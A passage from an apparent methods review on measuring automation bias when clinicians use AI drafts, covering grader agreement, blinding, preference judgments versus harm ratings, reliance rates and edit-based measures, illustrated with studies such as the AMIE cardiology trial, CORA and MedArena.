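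It's also unclear how often the revised ratings were right. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.083 before the surgeons saw the reference answers and 0.130 afterwards. Leon and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to cases that had more than one acceptable treatment. Some surgeons may have deferred to the reference answer as they had to the AI, although they had been told to keep their own judgment. Because the surgeons didn't write their own answers before reading the AI's, the study can't measure how much the AI changed their treatment decisions.

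A study of automation bias can underestimate the added harm if graders accept more errors in the assisted arm, where more of the text comes from an AI. In the earlier example, the true harm rates were 3% for unaided answers and 5% for assisted ones. If a single grader's sensitivity is 70% for unaided answers but 50% for polished, AI-drafted ones, the reported rates are 7.0% and 7.3%. The difference almost disappears because the grader misses the same errors as the clinicians.

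One safeguard is to have graders list the main dangers of each case before they read any answers to it. After the graders' first ratings, researchers can show them a reference answer and let them revise. Researchers should keep both sets of ratings, since a change could mean the grader noticed a mistake or merely deferred to the reference.

### A grading procedure

Graders should start with training cases that include harmless answers, obvious dangers and borderline examples. They rate these separately and then compare their reasons. The reviewers in the 2016 study by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues trained this way, so that any remaining disagreement would reflect real differences of opinion rather than confusion about the form or an overlooked detail. Training is necessary, but it won't make a single grader reliable. The UK reviewers had a day and a half of training, with practice at home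 in between, and their ratings were still mostly noise.

Forster and colleagues suggest using a training set to choose reviewers as well. Researchers should then check whether candidates catch known errors, since reviewers who agree closely may all miss the same errors.

To blind the graders, researchers need to remove names, timestamps and any mention of AI, then mix the answers in random order. Each grader should rate answers to the same case from both arms. Otherwise, if a strict grader reads more of the assisted answers, that grader's strictness will look like harm from the drafts.

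An answer's style can also show graders which arm it came from. AI drafts often have headings, bullet points and complete sentences, while a busy physician may write "CT head, call neuro". The easiest solution is to give both arms the same form, with separate boxes for diagnosis, tests, treatment and follow-up. If answers are in free text, an editor or a program can reformat them all the same way, but someone who doesn't know the arms should compare a sample with the originals, because a careless edit could correct a dangerous dose or drop a warning. Differences in length and thoroughness will remain as clues, because removing them would change the medical content.

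After rating all the answers, graders should guess which arm each came from and explain why. If the arms are equal in size, random guesses will be right about half the time, and with 200 answers they will rarely be right more than 57% of the time. A higher figure shows that the blinding was imperfect, but not necessarily that the ratings are biased. A grader who expects AI to help may guess correctly because the assisted answers really are better. The graders' explanations help show whether they relied on quality, such as completeness, or on formatting, such as bullet points.

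Researchers can test for bias more directly by writing a terse and a polished version of some answers with known errors, then randomly choosing which version each grader sees. If graders catch fewer errors in the polished versions, hiding which arm each answer came from is not enough to make the comparison fair.

At least two graders should rate every answer independently. If that costs too much, a second grader can read every answer that the first flagged and a random sample of the unflagged answers from each arm. Rereading only the flagged answers would remove false alarms but would not find harm that the first grader missed.

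Answers with known errors, along with others that experts have confirmed are safe, also let researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity and correct the reported rate:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, this turns the single grader's 7.0% and 8.3% back into 3% and 5%. But the corrected rates are sensitive to small errors in the estimated specificity. If researchers estimated it at 94% when it was really 95%, they would get about 1.5% and 3.5%. The difference between the arms would still be two percentage points if graders were equally accurate in both.

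When graders disagree about severe harm, a third expert can adjudicate. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting such research, includes an example in which an expert reviewer settles discrepancies. The adjudicator should see both graders' written reasons, but not their names or the study arm. Sending the adjudicator some answers on which the graders agreed also helps, because both graders may have been wrong.

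Researchers should report agreement from before adjudication, since discussion can make graders look more reliable than they are. Two graders who talk may settle on the view of the more confident one. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.14 to 0.33 at first and 0.62 to 0.76 after they rated cases again, but another pair might not have reached the same verdicts. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofer and others in which discussion barely raised kappa between different pairs of reviewers, from 0.36 to 0.40.

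Before grading starts, researchers should also decide how many graders must call an answer harmful for it to count as harmful. They can still publish the harm rate at each threshold, so readers can see whether the difference between the arms depends on the threshold.

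## Asking experts which answer they prefer

An expert who struggles to score a single answer may find it easy to say which of two is better. Researchers therefore often ask graders which answer they prefer, and some make this their main outcome. A preference is quick to collect and draws on everything the grader knows, but it doesn't record the reason for the choice, and the preferred answer may be the more dangerous one.

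### How to collect a preference

For each case, researchers pair an answer from the assisted arm with one from the unaided arm and show both to a blinded grader. A program should randomize the order of the two answers, because position can affect the choice. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French site for comparing chatbots, cites earlier studies that linked preferences to an answer's position and length.

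If graders can't declare a tie, every pair produces a vote, but some of those votes are nearly random. If ties are allowed, a tie between two good answers looks the same as a tie between two dangerous ones. A study of harm should distinguish these two kinds of tie. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a website where clinicians compare answers from two language models and can choose either answer, a tie or "neither".

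Graders can also choose between parts of the answers. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2024) tested AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google. Their grading form had one question about the entire response and nine about parts of it, such as the diagnosis and the management plan. Three general cardiologists assessed 204 patients, many with suspected inherited heart disease, and revised their assessments at least two months later while viewing AMIE's. Blinded subspecialists preferred the revised version in 63.7% of cases and the original in 3.4%.

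Graders' answers to the separate questions show where this preference came from. They preferred the revised management plan in 55.8% of cases, but called the two referral decisions a tie in 97.1%. None of the ten questions covered which answer would be safer to act on, and researchers studying harm should add one that does.

A preference also doesn't measure how much better an answer is. Many of the cardiologists' revisions were small, such as adding a recommendation to screen the patient's relatives. One useful line is enough to make an expert prefer one of two otherwise identical answers. Some revisions may also have come from taking a second look rather than from AMIE, since no group revised its answers without AMIE.

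### Why graders may prefer a more harmful answer

A preference can capture what a rubric misses. Two plans for a patient with a sudden, severe headache might list the same ten actions, but one puts the urgent brain scan first and the other ninth, after advice about caffeine. The plans would get the same rubric score, though almost any physician would prefer the first. Graders can also react to a danger that nobody put on the rubric.

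However, some differences are much easier to see than others. Graders can spot an extra paragraph about follow-up at a glance, but they have to check a dose to know that it is wrong. They also have to combine everything into one choice, so several small advantages can outweigh one serious error. Both problems would favour the assisted arm if AI drafts make answers longer and more fluent but no safer.

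The MedArena votes provide some evidence about which answers clinicians prefer. The 357 voters were mostly physicians, from a wide range of specialties, and they asked the models their own questions. Across 1,571 votes, the median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. Length was no longer a significant predictor after Wu, Wu and colleagues adjusted for formatting and for which model wrote the answer, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect. Bold text still predicted preference. It was also one of the most stable correlates of votes in *What Wins a Vote?*, which covered about 137,000 votes, not limited to clinicians.

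Voters gave a reason for about a tenth of the MedArena votes. Roughly a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and a fifth concerned accuracy. Half of the comparisons took 55 seconds or less, although a typical pair of answers would total more than 1,000 words. Few people could read that much carefully in a minute, let alone check it.

None of this proves that the clinicians were biased. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary action, and missing actions made up most of the severe errors by AI systems in NOHARM. *What Wins a Vote?* notes that an earlier study adjusted a chatbot ranking for style but couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Researchers need a separate judgment of whether each answer was harmful to distinguish bias from a preference for better answers.

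*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' preferences between AI models with judgments of clinical safety. It concludes that preference rankings don't reliably reflect clinical safety and can rank persuasive or well-presented answers above safer, more cautious ones.

The 2024 AMIE study had a similar result. Subspecialists preferred AMIE's own assessments in 45.1% of cases and the cardiologists' unaided ones in 39.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they found clinically significant errors in 20.6% of AMIE's assessments and only 10.8% of the cardiologists'. About 65% of AMIE's errors involved potentially unnecessary care, mostly non-invasive tests, so twice as many errors probably didn't mean twice as much serious harm. Still, preferences alone would have suggested that AMIE was at least as good as the cardiologists.

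Graders don't always prefer AI text. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of expertise compared physicians' advice about drug treatment with ChatGPT's. Each preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of 70 cases, and each found more factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. They agreed very closely on which answer was better (0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance), but much less on which answers contained factual errors (0.49). Graders can therefore agree on the better answer without having noticed the same errors.

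### The AMIE cardiology trial

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed the earlier study. Nine general cardiologists at Stanford assessed the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, and the researchers randomly chose one of them to work with AMIE. That cardiologist could read AMIE's completed assessment and ask it questions in a chat window. Both cardiologists could see the written test reports and the raw data, such as heart scans, while AMIE had only the reports.

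One of three blinded subspecialists then compared each pair of assessments, which appeared in random order. The subspecialist chose the better one, with ties allowed, and answered yes-or-no questions about each assessment. The table shows the main percentages as counts.

| Outcome, out of 107 | With AMIE | Without AMIE | Reported P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (22 ties) | 50 (46.7%) | 35 (32.7%) | 0.02 |
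| Preferred for management | 49 (45.8%) | 32 (29.9%) | 0.008 |
| Preferred for further tests | 47 (43.9%) | 33 (30.8%) | 0.03 |
| Clinically significant error | 14 (13.1%) | 26 (24.3%) | 0.033 |
| Missing content | 19 (17.8%) | 40 (37.4%) | 0.0021 |

The assisted answers did better on every row. The results for errors and missing content are more useful than the preferences, because they show that the assisted answers were more complete and had fewer faults, as well as appealing more to the graders. The results apply to cardiologists working slightly outside their field, with patients they would normally refer to a subspecialist. Family doctors or trainees might respond to AMIE quite differently.

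The trial's evidence on preference is weaker than the reported P values suggest. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two arms were equal. The simplest test for paired preferences is a sign test, which leaves out the ties and treats the other 85 choices as fair coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 35 would happen by chance about 13% of the time (P ≈ 0.13).

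O'Sullivan and colleagues instead used a two-proportion z-test, which treats 50 out of 107 and 35 out of 107 as results from two separate groups. Both counts came from the same 107 comparisons, and a grader who chose one answer could not also choose the other. Ignoring this makes the difference look more precise than it is. The z-test uses a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 8.5.

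The researchers probably used one-sided tests, which count only differences in AMIE's favour, though their methods section doesn't say so. The choice of test doesn't fully explain the reported 0.02, because the usual two-sided z-test, which counts large differences in either direction, gives 0.036. The one-sided version gives 0.018. For management, the one-sided test gives 0.008, exactly as reported, and the two-sided test gives 0.017. The third P value, reported as 0.03, doesn't match as well, but the one-sided result of 0.024 is closer than the two-sided result of 0.048.

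With a two-sided sign test, none of the three preferences would be significant at the 0.05 level. The overall difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 31. Graders may well have preferred the assisted answers, but the trial was too small to establish this. Only one subspecialist judged each pair, so the trial also can't show how often two would agree.

For errors and missing content, the researchers used McNemar's test, which does suit paired data. The test uses only the pairs in which one answer had the fault and the other didn't. The researchers don't say whether these tests were one-sided either. If they were, the two-sided P value would be about 0.07 for errors and 0.004 for missing content, so the reduction in missing content is the trial's most secure result.

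### Whether the errors came from AMIE

Fourteen assisted answers contained a clinically significant error, and the trial can't show how many of them came from AMIE. A cardiologist might have made the mistake unaided, copied it from AMIE's assessment or picked it up in the chat. The paper gives no grades for AMIE's own assessments, so readers can't check whether the same errors appeared there.

In the supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, one grader objects that an assisted answer mentioned mavacamten, a drug for patients whose thickened heart muscle obstructs blood flow, when the patient had no obstruction. Graders in the 2024 study had criticised AMIE itself for recommending mavacamten inappropriately, so the cardiologist may have taken the idea from AMIE. But the trial used a newer version of AMIE, and a cardiologist could make this mistake without help.

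The cardiologists also reported AMIE's mistakes themselves, and in seven cases (6.5%) they reported a hallucination, meaning a claim that the patient's records didn't support, that was likely to be clinically significant. A study of automation bias needs to count the hallucinations that clinicians miss, but the cardiologists could report only the ones they noticed. This weakens the reassurance that O'Sullivan and colleagues take from cardiologists identifying hallucinations "most often".

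The figures for individual cardiologists show why self-reports are hard to interpret. One reported a significant hallucination in three of ten cases and said AMIE slowed the work down in seven. Another reported no hallucinations in 14 cases and said AMIE cut the time by more than half in 13 of them. The second cardiologist may have received better drafts or checked them less carefully.

Graders found missing content in 19 assisted answers, but cardiologists said that AMIE had missed something in only seven cases. So in at least 12 cases, the graders found a gap in the answer but the cardiologist had reported none in AMIE's work. In each, either the cardiologist left out something that AMIE had included, which would be under-reliance, or both missed it.

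### How much depends on personal taste

Even graders who notice every error may weigh the errors differently. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) asked seven cancer specialists at a German university hospital to rate 50 AI-written letters. Each letter explained to a patient the findings of a molecular tumour board, a panel that uses the genetics of a cancer to recommend treatment. Two specialists independently marked the errors in each letter and scored from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the draft to a colleague.

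Letters with more errors, or more serious ones, tended to get lower scores. The correlation was −0.54, so errors accounted for a little under 30% of the variation in the ratings' ranks. The rest reflects other aspects of quality, personal taste and inconsistency.

The specialists' standards seemed to differ widely. One gave a low score (6 or less) to two of 14 letters, while another gave a low score to 12 of 14. Two specialists gave 24 of the 46 low scores. The specialists didn't all read the same letters, so some may have had a worse batch. But if they had shared one standard and received their letters at random, a specialist with 14 letters would usually have given between three and ten low scores. Differences in taste therefore probably explain a good part of the gap, although Pakull and colleagues say their design couldn't separate taste from quality.

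The scores also gave little indication that some letters could harm patients. The researchers had used AI to produce two versions of each letter, giving it an example to imitate for only one of them. Specialists found at least one critical error, meaning one that put the patient at risk of harm, in ten of the 25 letters written from an example and five of the 25 others. The median scores were close, at 6.5 and 7 respectively. With so few letters, both differences could be due to chance.

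Asking graders which of two answers they prefer removes the effect of general strictness, because a strict grader who dislikes both answers can still say which is better. A grader's taste for a particular style still affects the result. For example, a grader who values thoroughness may favour the longer answer in every pair. In the AMIE trial, the overall result could reflect the tastes of just three people. As with harm ratings, at least two graders should judge each pair, and researchers should report each grader's preferences separately.

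### Comparing preference with harm

The best way to find out whether graders prefer harmful answers is to collect judgments of harm and preference and compare them pair by pair. Totals for each arm aren't enough, because different patterns can produce the same totals. The table below shows two invented patterns that match the AMIE trial's totals for preferences and errors, assuming both answers contained an error in four of the pairs. Each cell gives the number of times graders preferred the assisted answer, preferred the unaided answer and declared a tie.

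| Which answer had an error | Pairs | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted only | 10 | 1 / 8 / 1 | 7 / 2 / 1 |
| Unaided only | 22 | 18 / 2 / 2 | 9 / 10 / 3 |
| Both or neither | 75 | 31 / 25 / 19 | 34 / 23 / 18 |
| Total | 107 | 50 / 35 / 22 | 50 / 35 / 22 |

In 32 pairs, only one answer had an error. Graders preferred the faulty answer in three of those pairs in Pattern A and 17 in Pattern B. The first row is the most important for automation bias because it contains the pairs in which only the clinician with the AI draft made an error. In Pattern B, graders preferred the assisted answer in seven of those ten pairs, so a study that reported only preferences would count most of these failures as successes. The AMIE paper gives only the totals, so readers can't tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

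Studies that use a severity scale can identify the pairs in which one answer was more harmful. They should report how often graders preferred that answer, separately for when it came from the assisted arm and when it came from the unaided arm. They should also report ties in these pairs, since a grader who called a tie between a safe answer and a dangerous one may have overlooked the danger.

Graders should rate the harm of each answer before they choose between them. If they choose first, they may be reluctant to call the winner dangerous. Looking for dangers first also makes them less likely to choose on polish alone. On the AMIE trial's form, the preference questions came above the questions about errors, so if the subspecialists worked down the page, they chose a winner before they reached the questions about errors.

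If the same expert rates harm and states a preference, an expert who misses a wrong dose may prefer the answer that contains it and also rate that answer as safe. The results would then show no conflict between preference and harm. If the budget allows, researchers should have one group of experts rate harm and another state preferences. In a study with planted errors, they can also check how often experts preferred an answer that still contained one.

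## Tracing what clinicians took from the draft

The AMIE trial couldn't show how many of the errors in the assisted answers came from AMIE. A harmful answer from an assisted clinician is evidence of over-deference only if the harm came from the draft and the clinician would probably have avoided it otherwise. To find out, researchers can record what clinicians think before they see the advice, or compare the finished text with the draft.

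### Answers before and after the advice

The most informative cases in an answer-then-revise study are those where either the clinician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues proposed a rate for each situation:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that clinicians corrected, out of those for which the AI was right.
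- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that clinicians kept, out of those for which the AI was wrong.

Low relative AI reliance is a sign of under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance is a sign of over-deference. The latter is because every right answer a clinician gives up is a harmful reversal. Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

Neither rate means much by itself. A clinician who always adopts the AI's answer has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, and one who never changes an answer has the reverse. Clinicians who can't tell good advice from bad switch equally often in both situations, so their two rates add up to about 100%. A higher total means the clinician has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

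Comparing these rates between groups can mislead, because each clinician's first answers determine which cases count. Trainees' correct first answers are mostly on easy cases, where wrong advice is easier to reject, while specialists' also include hard cases. Trainees could therefore have higher relative self-reliance even if they are more deferential on any given case. It is safer to compare the groups on cases that nearly everyone in both gets right unaided.

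The rates also leave out cases where the clinician and the AI were both wrong. A clinician who replaces a harmless mistake with the AI's dangerous one has deferred in a way that could injure the patient, but neither rate changes. To detect this, researchers need harm grades for the clinician's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice.

### The CORA study

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) calculated both rates for 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. All but three had completed residency, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after that. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

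After answering a question unaided, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

Overall, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 harmful reversals. They were right both times in 498 decisions and wrong both times in 105. The table also divides the decisions by whether CORA was right. Its first two rows come from figures in the paper, and the other two follow by subtraction.

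| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

The physicians accepted CORA's correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they needed it, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. When they had the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%, and gave it up in the other 35%. The two rates total about 129%, which means that the physicians could partly tell good advice from bad.

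The second row contains only 17 harmful reversals, six fewer than the overall count of 23. Chanda and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the table is right, the other six happened when the physician and CORA had agreed on the right answer and the physician then switched to a wrong one. That seems odd, but misread passages or wrong clicks could account for six of the 473 decisions in that row (1.3%). The researchers may instead have counted six physicians as resisting CORA's advice when they switched from the right answer to a wrong one that CORA hadn't chosen. In either case, no more than 17 of the 23 reversals could have ended at CORA's wrong answer. Attributing all 23 to the AI would overstate over-deference by about a third.

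The study had no control group that reconsidered without AI, so some of the changes could have come from taking a second look. The table suggests this effect was small, since physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong answers when CORA was wrong too. But those questions may have been harder than average, and CORA's wrong answer may have pulled physicians away from the right one.

The physicians lost more right answers by relying too little on CORA (61) than by deferring to it too much (17). They would have scored 87.5% by copying CORA every time. But the study didn't grade harm, and a wrong exam answer could mean a slightly less effective cream or a missed melanoma. The 17 reversals could therefore have mattered more than the 61 missed corrections, or much less.

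Chanda and colleagues expect automation bias to bring relative self-reliance close to zero, and they say the physicians did not show that pattern. That standard is too strict, because clinicians would meet it only if they abandoned almost every right answer when the AI disagreed. A physician who does so a third of the time still over-defers in those cases, and resisting bad advice in other cases does not make those patients safer.

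The citations seem to have strongly influenced whether physicians followed CORA. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did. Physicians also accepted CORA's right answers more often when they judged a citation supportive (76.9%) than when they didn't (34.0%).

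The two self-reliance rates are imprecise because they come from so few decisions, but the gap between them is too large to attribute to chance. Its cause is less clear. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look well founded even if the passage doesn't support it. But physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. An experiment could settle this by randomly pairing right and wrong answers with strong citations, irrelevant ones or none.

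The conditions also differed from ordinary work in ways that could affect deference. The physicians had to judge every passage before they could revise, whereas busy clinicians may not open the citations. But the researchers had also asked them not to consult colleagues or other references, either of which might have exposed CORA's mistakes. The study drew its questions only from those for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, less than half of the original set. CORA may be wrong more often on the rest.

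### Matching harm to the draft

When clinicians see the draft before they answer, researchers have no unaided answer to compare with the final one. They can instead check each harmful error in the final answer against the draft. Graders who haven't seen the draft first list the wrong and missing actions in every answer. Someone else then checks whether the draft contained the same wrong action or left out the same necessary one.

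A match should depend on the medical content, not the wording. If a draft recommends ibuprofen to a patient with kidney disease and the clinician writes "anti-inflammatories as needed", the answer contains the same danger in different words. An omitted action leaves no text to compare, so the person checking needs a list of the actions the case requires.

Researchers should check the unaided answers in the same way. Those clinicians never saw the draft, so any match shows how often people make the same mistake by themselves. In the invented example in the section on study arms, 20 cases had a harmful draft, and there were four harmful answers in the unaided arm and eight in the assisted arm. Matching might divide them like this:

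| Harm in the final answer | Unaided arm | Assisted arm |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the draft | 1 | 6 |
| Different from the draft | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

Six assisted answers repeat the draft's error, but one would probably have contained it anyway, so the draft accounts for about five. Comparing total mistakes between assisted and unassisted clinicians gives only four, because the assisted clinicians made one fewer mistake of other kinds. Researchers can't tell which of the six clinicians over-deferred by matching their errors to the draft's; they also need the answer each clinician gave before seeing the draft.

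*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* shows how much a comparison with unaided notes can matter. Researchers audited 50 AI drafts of discharge notes and found omissions in six. Six physicians had also written notes for those patients without AI, and 21 of these 36 notes (58%) left out the same item as the draft. A reviewer who saw only the assisted notes might have blamed the draft for every omission.

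The researchers take the shared omissions as a sign that the items were minor. That is plausible, but physicians can also overlook the same important item, so graders should still judge how much harm each omission could do.

The audit also found one draft that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this from their notes, and the least experienced left it in. Invented facts are the easiest errors to trace because clinicians writing without a draft rarely make the same ones, so this error almost certainly came from the draft. But one error and six physicians are too few to show whether inexperience makes physicians defer more to drafts.

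### Revisions to written plans

Researchers can combine the two methods by collecting a full written plan before and after the advice. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, with nine board-certified primary care physicians who had a median of 11 years' experience after residency. For each of 200 invented patients, one physician wrote a plan, read a recommendation from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and could then revise the plan.

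A language model graded the plans against BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. The share of plans that followed the BMJ guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. On a four-level scale, 51 plans moved up and six moved down.

The physicians left 22.1% of their plans unchanged on cases typical of a primary care clinic, but only 7.5% on cases that would normally go to a specialist. They may have deferred more outside their own field, or needed more help there. The share of specialist cases with an acceptable plan doubled, from 30.2% to 60.4%, which means much of the advice they took was useful. An unchanged plan is also ambiguous, because the physician may have rejected the advice or found that it matched what they had already written.

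Bergamaschi and colleagues also looked for edits that made a plan worse. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment to 4.0% of plans, dropped a required diagnostic test from 3.5%, and dropped a required treatment, consultation or follow-up from 0.5%. In one case, a physician took several of the AI's suggestions but rejected its advice to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test.

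They call detrimental edits rare, but the percentages are shares of all 200 plans, including those where the AI's advice was sound and clinicians had no bad recommendation to copy. Suppose the AI made an inappropriate recommendation in 20 cases and all eight harmful additions came from those cases. The physicians would then have accepted 40% of the bad advice they received, even though harmful additions made up only 4% of all plans. Relative self-reliance avoids this problem by counting only the cases where the AI was wrong.

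The percentages also don't show which bad edits came from the AI because, as Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge, no group revised its plans without AI. A physician might drop a test because the AI hadn't recommended it or because it seemed unnecessary on a second look. Checking each edit against the AI's text would help distinguish these explanations.

The grading may also have missed some dangerous edits. The researchers checked the grading software against physicians only on plans written by AI, and the physicians put just one of those plans in the most dangerous category. So there is little evidence about how well the software recognises a serious mistake by a physician.

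Another program turned short notes such as "no change" into complete plans before grading, and it could have introduced or removed errors.

### Counting edits

Matching harm takes expert time, so many researchers measure how much clinicians change the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that edit distance and message length were common measures in studies of AI-drafted replies. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Researchers often divide it by the length of the text to get the percentage edited.

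Edit distance is a poor measure of how dangerous an error in the draft is. Correcting a tenfold underdose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds one character, less than 0.1% of a 1,500-character note. Moving a paragraph from the top of the note to the bottom can take hundreds of character changes without altering the advice.

The share of drafts that clinicians sign unedited is even easier to collect, but a lower share can go with more harm. Suppose 5% of a tool's drafts are harmful. On one ward, physicians correct every harmful draft and sign the other 95% unedited. On another, physicians add a friendly opening line to every draft but miss all the errors, so none go out unedited. The second ward looks more careful by this measure, but 5% of the drafts it sends are still harmful, compared with none on the first.

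Clinicians may make few edits because the drafts are good or because they defer to them. To distinguish the two, researchers can compare how clinicians edit sound and faulty drafts of the same case, for example by planting errors in one version. Vigilant clinicians will leave most sound drafts alone and correct the faulty ones. If clinicians edit both by the same amount, they probably haven't noticed the errors.

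In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested a tool at NYU Langone Health that drafts a summary of a patient's hospital stay. They chose 100 general medicine admissions lasting four to eight days. Each had an AI draft and a summary that the patient's own physicians had written at the time.

Ten internal medicine residents improved both versions without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. On average, they edited 31.5% of the AI drafts and 44.8% of the physicians' summaries.

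Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better, and some of their other figures support this. Residents removed about as much text from the AI drafts as from the physicians' summaries (396 and 422 characters on average) but added much less (197 and 359), as we would expect if the AI drafts had fewer gaps. The AI drafts were also about 25% longer, which explains part of the difference in percentages. The difference in total characters edited was not statistically significant.

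However, the edited AI drafts also seemed to contain more errors. Eight attending physicians who specialise in hospital care compared the edited versions, with two rating each pair. They judged that the physician-written summary had fewer false statements in 52 of 200 ratings and that the AI draft did in 19, with 129 ties. They also rated the AI drafts more complete, and saw no clear difference in overall quality. The percentage edited would not have shown the added completeness or errors.

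Most of the differences in accuracy were slight, and the attendings attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues didn't assess whether the errors could harm patients.

They list automation bias as one possible cause, along with the model, the prompt and the study's design. The attendings rated only the edited versions, so the AI drafts may have had more errors before editing. If residents reduced four errors to two in the AI drafts and two to one in the physicians' summaries, they caught half in each, and deference to AI wouldn't explain the difference. Counting errors before and after editing would show whether the residents caught a smaller share of those in the AI drafts.

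The residents also didn't know which drafts came from an AI, though some may have guessed from the style. If they did check the AI drafts less carefully, it may have been because the text was fluent and complete rather than because they trusted a machine. Both tasks involved editing, so the study can't show how many errors the residents would have made in summaries they wrote themselves.

Small and colleagues tried to measure changes in meaning instead of characters. They used a language model to represent each summary as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. By this measure, editing changed the AI drafts by 2.4% and the physicians' summaries by 4.9%. They explain that a note about pneumonia would be closer to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. A measure that mainly captures the subject of a note may barely change when a dose is altered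 or a "not" is deleted, so it can't replace a check for harmful statements.

### Comparing assisted text with unaided text

Any two good replies to the same patient will have a lot in common, so a similarity score needs a baseline. One baseline is how closely the draft matches what clinicians write when they haven't seen it. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, a study they ran in 2023. Six attending radiation oncologists first wrote their own replies to messages from invented cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's drafts. Each physician handled 26 messages in each stage.

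The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited replies. Researchers recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply included, such as education, self-care advice or an instruction to come in. The mix of content in the edited replies differed greatly from that in the physicians' own replies, but not detectably from that in the drafts. Physicians also agreed more about what to include when they used the drafts, with a kappa of 0.52 compared with 0.10 for their own replies.

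Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. The results are good evidence that the drafts influenced what physicians wrote, but weaker evidence of over-deference, because physicians who carefully checked a sound draft and kept most of it would also have moved closer to the draft and to one another. The categories record which topics a reply covers and don't assess whether its advice is right.

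The drafts might cause harm by omission, because they were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination, urgent or not. Physicians thought that sending a draft unedited risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and death in one, mostly because the draft got the urgency of the problem wrong or failed to convey it. But these ratings apply to the drafts before editing, and physicians probably corrected the dangerous errors they noticed. To find over-deference, researchers would have to identify the patients who needed to come in and check whether the physician's own reply told them to and the edited draft did not.

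Word overlap is an easier way to measure similarity. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study in a non-English-speaking hospital, reports that clinicians chose to start from the draft in 58% of cases. Among those who kept more than a tenth of the draft, the overlap was 0.86 on ROUGE-1, a score based on shared single words. The researchers take this to mean that 86% of the draft reached the patient.

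This overstates how much clinicians relied on the drafts, because it leaves out those who discarded nearly everything. Counting single words also ignores their order, so "take the tablets, not the injection" and "take the injection, not the tablets" would overlap perfectly. The score roughly measures how much text clinicians reused, but not whether they were right to reuse it.

### Evidence from clinical use

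Studies in working hospitals and clinics are less artificial than simulations, but few trace errors from the draft to the final text. From August to October 2025, an AI system called MedAgentBrief drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays at one Stanford inpatient unit. Stanford (2026) describes the summaries as safe.

The unit's attending physicians used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented information in two. They rated 88 of them as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm.

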